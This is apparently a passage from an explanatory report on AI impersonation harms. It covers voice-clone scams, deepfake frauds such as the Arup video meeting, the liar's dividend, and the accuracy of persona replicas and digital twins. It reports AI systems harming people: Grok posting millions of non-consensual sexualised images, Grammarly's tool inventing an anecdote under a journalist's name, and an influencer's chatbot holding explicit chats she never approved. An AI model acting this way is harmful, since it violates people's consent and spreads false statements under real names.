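| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance, including calls from "relatives" | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals typically impersonate a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. They may use a cloned voice as well as email.

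The FBI gives no total for scams that use cloned voices. Its AI category also includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages or helped to create a dating profile. The closest figure for the grandmother's situation is the just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams. It is unclear whether this covers only calls with AI voices, but even if it does, it is less than 1% of the AI total.

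The real losses could be much higher, because many victims never report a scam and, as the FBI points out, many don't realise how far AI was involved. But some victims may blame AI for a scam by a skilled human mimic. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses in 2025, but the FBI's figures for older victims had no AI category in 2023 or 2024, so they don't yet show a trend. The Federal Trade Commission's figures include $7.9 billion lost to investment scams in 2025, but that total doesn't separate scams that used AI voices from those that didn't.

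Forecasts from the security industry are much less useful. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, recommends family code words while citing its own prediction that cybercrime will cost the world $12.2 trillion a year by 2031, nearly 600 times the losses in the FBI's report. The prediction covers every kind of cybercrime in every country, so it is not an estimate of the harm from voice clones.

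### A fake kidnapping and a fake meeting

In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano told a US Senate subcommittee about callers who claimed to have kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter and demanded a ransom. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* reports that an imitation of the girl's voice deceived DeStefano until she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip.

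Her testimony is good evidence of how such a call affects a parent, but weaker evidence that the callers used a clone, because a terrified mother might also mistake a stranger's sobbing for her child's. Arshad (2026) reported another scam of this kind in October 2026, in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*.

The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million to fraud in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam but then joined a video meeting with replicas of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the videos in advance from existing footage. The people on screen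 gave instructions but hardly interacted with the employee, so the replicas did not have to hold a conversation.

Arup's loss was nearly as large as all the AI-related losses from business email compromise that the FBI recorded in 2025. Those losses came from 135 complaints and averaged about $224,000 per complaint. Adding a single case like Arup's would almost double the average, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical company might lose.

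### Sexual images on Grok

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave users a new way to edit photographs with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They could ask it to remove a woman's clothes, put her in a bikini or change her pose, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Grok did so in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children, and estimated a total of about 3 million in 11 days. About 23,000 of these appeared to show children, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

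The Center examined a sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI and classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It then applied that share to all the images Grok had made in the period:

0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million.

If the sample was random, chance would probably change the result by no more than about 30,000 either way. Classification errors could change it more, and so could the definition, because people disagree about when a picture of someone in a bikini is sexual. Neither estimate is a count of victims, because one user could make dozens of images of the same woman, and some images may have shown people who don't exist.

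X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people five days later, according to Newswav. The first change did little more than limit the abuse to people who paid. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened formal investigations. In the United States, the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule did not yet bind platforms, and many of the bikini pictures would probably have fallen outside it anyway.

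Few people who saw these pictures on Grok's own account could have mistaken them for real photographs. The women's main complaint is that strangers, colleagues or classmates could see sexual pictures of them that they never agreed to, so labelling or detecting the pictures as fake helps very little.

### Impersonating politicians and officials

In January 2024, New Hampshire Democrats received robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting again then. Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission soon ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices, and later fined Kramer $6 million. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. No good estimate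 exists of how many people stayed home because of the call.

Some later impostors have targeted a few powerful people instead of thousands of voters. In mid-June 2025, someone with an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable on 3 July, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) says. Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI*, reports that the impostor sent voicemails, so the voice clone didn't have to work in a live conversation.

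There is no public evidence that any of the five gave the impostor anything. A foreign minister can also ask an embassy whether a message is real, while someone who gets a call from a supposed tax official has a harder time checking. The FBI recorded 260 AI-related complaints about government impersonation in 2025, with losses of $7 million.

A fake can also reach people who have already made up their minds about the speaker. In March 2024, during Sudan's civil war, an Israeli news presenter posted a recording of what he said was a conversation between the army's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and a deputy. The presenter accused al-Burhan of organising an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers at the Sudanese organisation Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated.

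*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines 106 of the most-liked comments on the post, which aren't a representative sample of Sudanese opinion. The commenters generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it conflicted with their politics, not because they had noticed a flaw in the audio. Some believed the recording and rejected only the presenter's account of it. People who reject a fake for political reasons might reject a genuine recording for the same reasons.

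### Harm to the person copied

Fraud figures count the deceived person's losses but not the harm to the person who was cloned, such as a grandson whose family no longer trusts his calls or a celebrity whose face scammers used to persuade fans to invest.

In an experiment described by PsyPost, people watched deepfakes of political leaders appearing to express extreme or contradictory views, including one of the US politician Nancy Pelosi about the 2021 Capitol riot. Viewers who had liked a leader thought less of them afterwards, while those who already disliked the leader changed their ratings little. In the American part of the experiment, watching the video twice damaged the leader's reputation more than watching it once.

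Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the fake videos but didn't repair the leaders' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week, but if a fake appeared a few days before an election, the damage could last until people voted.

### Calling a real recording fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit of escaping blame by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The tactic is older than convincing voice clones. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

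*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested the tactic with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real politician's scandal or watched a video of it. Some then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician, while a comparison group saw none. In one response, the politician called the story false and, as Brookings quotes it, added that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In another, the politician blamed opponents.

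Both responses helped the politician against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Against video, the same claims produced a significant gain in support in only one of four comparisons, when the politician blamed opponents in the November 2022 experiment.

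Those results are reassuring about video, but they come from a time when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated one. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that politicians benefited greatly from calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake.

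Participants rated the politicians who lied at about 4.2 out of 7 for leadership, compared with 3.0 for those who apologised. The lie also made participants more suspicious of the clip. On a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated", their average rating was about 4.7 after the lie and 3.7 after the apology.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Schiff and colleagues compared a false claim about a video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the story is true. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work may well do worse than one who says nothing. Grohmann and colleagues also calculated that doubts about the clip accounted for 0.20 points of the lie's 1.22-point advantage, or about a sixth, so most of the advantage may have come from not admitting anything.

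Neither study found that the false claims reduced trust in the media, and neither tested audio-only recordings. False denials seem most likely to work for audio, because someone who denies a video has to explain away the face and the setting as well as the voice.

People may also start to doubt real recordings without anyone lying to them. In an experiment with 100 people, *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) found that watching realistic AI videos disrupted participants' confidence in the authentic videos they saw next.

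In court, a defendant can benefit from falsely claiming that a recording is a clone, even if the judges eventually reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who says that the audio in a video of an unlawful order is a clone. The two sides may then spend months and a lot of money on expert witnesses, and the judges may give the video less weight. This harms the victims of the order, who may have no other proof.

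### Calling back and family passwords

Hanging up and calling a known number is still the best defence against a cloned voice. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, also advises people to make the call themselves. This works even if the scammer has faked the number on the screen, since a new call to that number goes to its real owner. The exception is a SIM swap, in which criminals take over the number itself, but the FBI recorded only 971 SIM swap complaints in 2025.

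It takes a calm person to hang up on a relative who seems to be begging for help. A fake kidnapper may also threaten to hurt a child if the parent ends the call, in which case it would be better for someone else in the house to call the child from another phone.

A family password lets the grandmother check who is calling without hanging up. Arshad reports that a marketing professor who studies voices recommends one because a familiar voice lowers people's defences. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw code words as the only immediate protection. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind people and people with low vision prove their identity, describes a family that adopted code words after older people they knew received fake emergency calls.

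That is evidence people like the idea, but nobody seems to have measured whether families remember to ask for the password when a call comes. DeStefano wrote in her testimony that people have probably never interrupted a desperate relative to check who they were.

A relative may also forget the password in an emergency. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family 'safe word' against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes a security executive whose family practises using theirs. If a caller gives a grandmother the wrong word, she should call her grandson back, since the caller could be a scammer or her frightened grandson. She should also wait for the caller to say the word and give no hints.

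A company can guard against impersonation by requiring a second employee to approve large payments, after calling the person who requested the money on a number from the staff directory. This might have prevented the fraud at Arup, where an employee relied on a meeting that the criminals had arranged.

These precautions protect only people who might be deceived, not a woman whose photograph a stranger gives to Grok. She could prevent that only by keeping every picture of herself off the internet, which is too much to ask, and impossible if other people post pictures of her.

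## What goes wrong when a replica speaks for someone but gets them wrong?

A persona replica, a language model set up to answer as a particular person would, can harm that person even when everyone knows it is software. When its source material doesn't cover a question, the model has to make up an answer, and users may mistake that answer for the person's own opinion or advice.

Companies use such replicas to give expert advice, to chat with a celebrity's fans, and, as *digital twins*, to answer market researchers' questions in place of the people themselves. Some executives also have AI stand-ins. In May 2025 an avatar of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, head of the payments company Klarna, presented the company's quarterly results on video. This use is fairly safe because staff can check a script beforehand, but they can't check a chatbot's answers in advance.

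### Measuring how faithful a replica is

The obvious test is to ask a person and her replica the same questions and count how often they agree. But people don't always agree with themselves. Suppose our 20-year-old actor answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and two weeks later gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her replica matched 68 of her original answers, researchers would divide its score by hers:

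normalised accuracy = 68% / 80% = 85%.

The correction is fair, because nobody should expect a replica to predict her answers better than she can repeat them. But the 85% is easy to misread, because the replica still got 32 of the 100 answers wrong. At least 12 of those errors, and possibly all 32, were among the 80 answers she repeated.

Those numbers are close to the best-known result in the field. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built replicas of 1,052 Americans. AI software interviewed each person about their life and opinions for about two hours, and the researchers put the whole transcript into the model's prompt. The replicas matched 68.85% of participants' answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, and relative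 to that consistency, the replicas' normalised accuracy was 85%.

Given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, the model still scored 71%, so the interview added about 11 correct answers per 100 questions. In economic games, where participants chose, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, the interview didn't significantly change the size of the model's errors.

### Weaker results for individuals

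For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans so that researchers could build digital twins of them. In early tests, the twins scored 88% after the same kind of correction, which seemed to confirm Park's result.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The AI model GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

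The researchers used two main measures. Accuracy gives partial credit, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 83%. Correlation, which is at most 1, measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
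|---|---|---|
| No model, only random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of someone's answers about personality, reasoning and spending were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 facts such as age, region and political party. The extra answers did help to rank people, but with a correlation of 0.197, the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Correcting for people's own inconsistency would raise the correlation, but it would still be low. For example, if people's answers correlated at 0.6 from one occasion to the next, the corrected correlation would be 0.33 (0.197 divided by 0.6).

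### How both results can be true

Giving common answers can raise a replica's score on the measure behind Park's 85%, but Peng's correlation rises only when the replica tells people apart. Suppose a replica rates everyone's enjoyment of holidays at 6 out of 7, work at 4 and the dentist at 2. Ana's real ratings are 7, 4 and 1, so the replica follows her likes and dislikes perfectly from one question to the next. But it gives Ben the same ratings, so it can't show which of them enjoys holidays more.

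Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, but they calculated them across questions for each person, as in Ana's case. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which is a harder and usually more useful test. For example, a company that wants to know who will buy its product learns little from replicas that all give the same answer.

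The questions also differed. Language models have probably encountered a lot of writing about the General Social Survey, whereas many of the Columbia questions were new. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong *default effect*, a tendency to stay with the option already selected, in a classic published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The model may therefore have been reproducing the research literature instead of predicting what the participants would do.

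So 85% is a reasonable estimate of how well a replica predicts ordinary survey answers, but a poor guide to whether it would capture what is distinctive about a person on an unfamiliar subject. Customers presumably want the latter from a replica of a novelist or an expert.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1 with a setting that makes its answers less random.

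Results on the General Social Survey are more encouraging. In a later version of their paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Replicas built from the interview alone matched 69.4% of people's answers, hardly more than in 2024. Adding each person's survey answers raised this by about three percentage points. In one comparison, replicas built from both sources matched the person's answers 73% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 80% of the time when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 91%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra personal data, not the newer model.

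Replicas built from both sources still predicted choices in the economic games poorly, with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, so the detailed personal information did not improve the predictions.

### Replicas make people too similar and too predictable

In the Columbia tests, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also closer to replicas built from demographic facts alone than to the people they represented. Park's newer results show that more personal information reduces these errors without removing them:

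| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of effects in experiments, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The second row measures a kind of stereotyping. The replicas' opinions fit their political labels much more closely than real people's opinions do, which fit only loosely. A conservative who wants stricter gun laws is therefore at particular risk of being misrepresented by her replica, because the model will tend to give the stereotypically conservative answer.

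Other errors make people seem more sensible than they are. Peng's twins tended to correctly answer factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. They also expressed more trust in other people and more willingness to accept hiring by algorithm. So an employer who surveyed twins of its staff about an automated hiring system could conclude that the staff had no objection when many of them did.

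The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Park's newer replicas had smaller accuracy gaps by education and income when they used interviews and surveys, so better data may solve much of this problem. For now, buyers can't easily guess where a twin will fail. Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how the twins would behave, and they were mostly wrong.

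A chatbot that writes in somebody's name is harder to evaluate than one that picks from a list of answers, because similar wording is not a reliable sign that two pieces of advice agree on the point that matters, and different wording is not a reliable sign that they disagree. The 85% figure doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes its own answers, even if its maker uses the same method.

### Grammarly's borrowed experts

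Grammarly's "Expert Review" gave advice under the names of real writers to customers who paid $12 a month. A user who submitted an article might see the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and short comments beside the text, such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert and a button that inserted sample wording, according to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026).

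The company published a disclaimer that the experts had no affiliation with the product and hadn't endorsed it, but Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it* found the disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page. Futurism reported that Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, who was also imitated, complained that check marks beside the names made the feature look official.

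Angwin said that Grammarly's edits in her name made sentences "worse, more complex", according to LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). In one case the tool suggested a passage about a woman whose private medical details went to Facebook without her knowledge, with a button to paste it into an article. Angwin wrote that the tool had made up the anecdote. An invented anecdote is much more damaging to an investigative journalist than a clumsy sentence, because a user could publish a false story on what looked like her advice.

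Shishir Mehrotra, chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, argued in an interview with Patel that people deserve attribution when someone uses their work (The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*). That is right for a quotation, but Angwin never wrote these suggestions. Attributing them to her misinformed the user and gave her credit she didn't want.

Superhuman disabled the feature on 11 March 2026, the day Angwin sued. Mehrotra said the company would look for a way to give experts "real control over how they want to be represented", but called the legal claims meritless, according to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. The proposed class action is before Judge John Koeltl in federal court in New York. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed only the filing as of June, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

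### Who corrects the record?

Angwin found out about her replica from a news report, because Grammarly hadn't told her or the hundreds of others whose names it was using. Times Higher Education found that they included fairly obscure academics, whom journalists are less likely to warn than a famous writer like Stephen King.

Correcting a persona replica is harder in some ways than correcting a fake video. A video is usually one file that many people can see, so the person in it can find it, reply publicly and ask a platform to remove it. Grammarly's Expert Review gave each user different comments in private. Angwin couldn't know what it had told them, and a public denial might never reach a student who had already handed in an essay. Grammarly was much better placed to tell its paying customers that the experts had played no part.

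The student might also blame Angwin for a bad grade, as her complaint suggests. There is little evidence so far of how often such advice damages a reputation or a relationship. The risk could be greater if people let replicas act for them in private life. Peng and colleagues mention twins that would negotiate or date on a person's behalf. Their twins seemed to give more socially acceptable answers than the people did, so someone might grow fond of a twin and then be disappointed by the less agreeable person it represents.

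### Would a more accurate replica do less harm?

A more accurate replica would misstate a person's opinions less often, but it could also reveal more of what they really think. Park's participants talked about their childhoods, families and political views. To protect their privacy, the researchers required a review before others could use the replicas' individual answers to new questions.

Even a careful speaker may reveal more than she intends. In their interviews, participants stated the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Some inferences are harmless, such as guessing that a full-time student has no supervisor at work. But the same method could help an employer guess the religion or politics of someone who had chosen to keep them private.

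A replica's wrong guess can also invade the privacy of the person it imitates. If it leads an insurer to believe that she drinks heavily, she may have to disclose facts about her health to prove otherwise. Greater accuracy could also make the remaining errors more dangerous. People have good reason to check a replica that gets 30% of its answers wrong, but most would probably stop checking one that gets only 5% wrong.

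A replica needs much less personal material than its maker might collect. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, the share of matching answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full answers with a summary about a tenth as long, and the replicas performed about as well. A company could ask for less material, or keep a summary and delete the recording, without losing much accuracy. It would still need the person's permission, because a shorter file can contain the most sensitive facts.

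### Does the law cover text without a voice or face?

Publicity law mostly doesn't cover text-only imitations unless they use the person's name, as Grammarly's did. Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which helped the voice actors who sued Lovo, covers names as well as voices, so Angwin doesn't have to prove that Grammarly's advice sounded like her.

According to *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026), a lawyer's analysis, a company without written consent is liable in New York if a court finds that it used someone's name for advertising or trade. Superhuman's best argument may be that it only named the writers as sources of ideas, as a textbook might. That would be more convincing if the tool had quoted their published advice instead of generating new advice under their names.

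Angwin is also suing under the law of California, where Superhuman has its headquarters. California courts can excuse a use that adds significant creative elements to a person's identity, so the company could argue that the AI's comments were new expression. The court may first have to decide whether California law applies. Schneider notes that most courts apply the law of the state where the person lives, and Angwin lives in New York. Hundreds of writers from different states would be harder to treat as one class if their claims fell under different laws.

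Leaving out a person's name makes a legal claim harder to bring, but not always impossible. Schneider warns that a company can still be liable if its product unmistakably points to one person. A chatbot that its maker advertised as "the horror novelist from Maine who wrote *Carrie*" would surely point to Stephen King.

Congress isn't close to protecting everyone's name. The NO FAKES bill doesn't cover text-only imitations. Another bill, the Student Athlete Fairness and Enforcement Act, would protect only the names of student athletes, as Angwin points out in an essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026). A federal rule against selling AI-generated advice under a real person's name without permission would be simpler than a right over writing style, and people could still learn from writers they admire.

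Defamation law might help if a replica's invented words seriously damaged someone's reputation. But the person would usually have to show that readers believed the words were hers, and mediocre editing advice might not harm her reputation enough.

### Who answers for an authorised replica?

Agreeing to be replicated doesn't make someone responsible for everything the replica generates. In 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie launched a chatbot of herself that charged fans $1 a minute. It soon had sexually explicit conversations with some of them, which Marjorie hadn't agreed to and said nobody had programmed it to have.

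Suppose our actor licenses a chatbot in her name, and it advises a fan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The company that runs the chatbot should normally bear most of the responsibility, because it chose the model, set the limits and could have tested how the chatbot answers medical questions, while the actor may have only recorded an interview.

A Canadian case from 2024 supports holding the company responsible. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. But the chatbot didn't imitate a real person, so the case doesn't settle whether someone who licensed their identity would share the blame.

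The actor's blame should depend on what she knew and controlled. She would have a much weaker excuse if she had recommended the chatbot for medical advice, or had kept taking a share of the fees after learning about its answers. Advertising is riskier for her. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, endorsements must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and the endorser can be liable as well as the advertiser. If the chatbot claims that she loves a face cream she has never tried, both she and the company could be liable.

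A stand-in for an executive creates a different problem, because employees may treat its answers as instructions. If a chatbot of the chief executive tells an employee that she can work from Spain for three months, she could reasonably believe she has permission. It would be unfair for the company to discipline her for going, since it chose to give the chatbot its chief executive's name. For decisions like this, the company should have the chatbot refer employees to a person who can give a binding answer.

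The actor's contract should let her stop the chatbot quickly and require the company to cover her costs if someone sues over its answers. She also needs a way to see what it is telling people, which Potter lacks with Iona. But fans may confide in the chatbot, and they haven't agreed to let the actor read their messages. The company could give her regular reports on the subjects the chatbot discusses and the mistakes it makes, along with sample conversations from fans who have agreed to share them.
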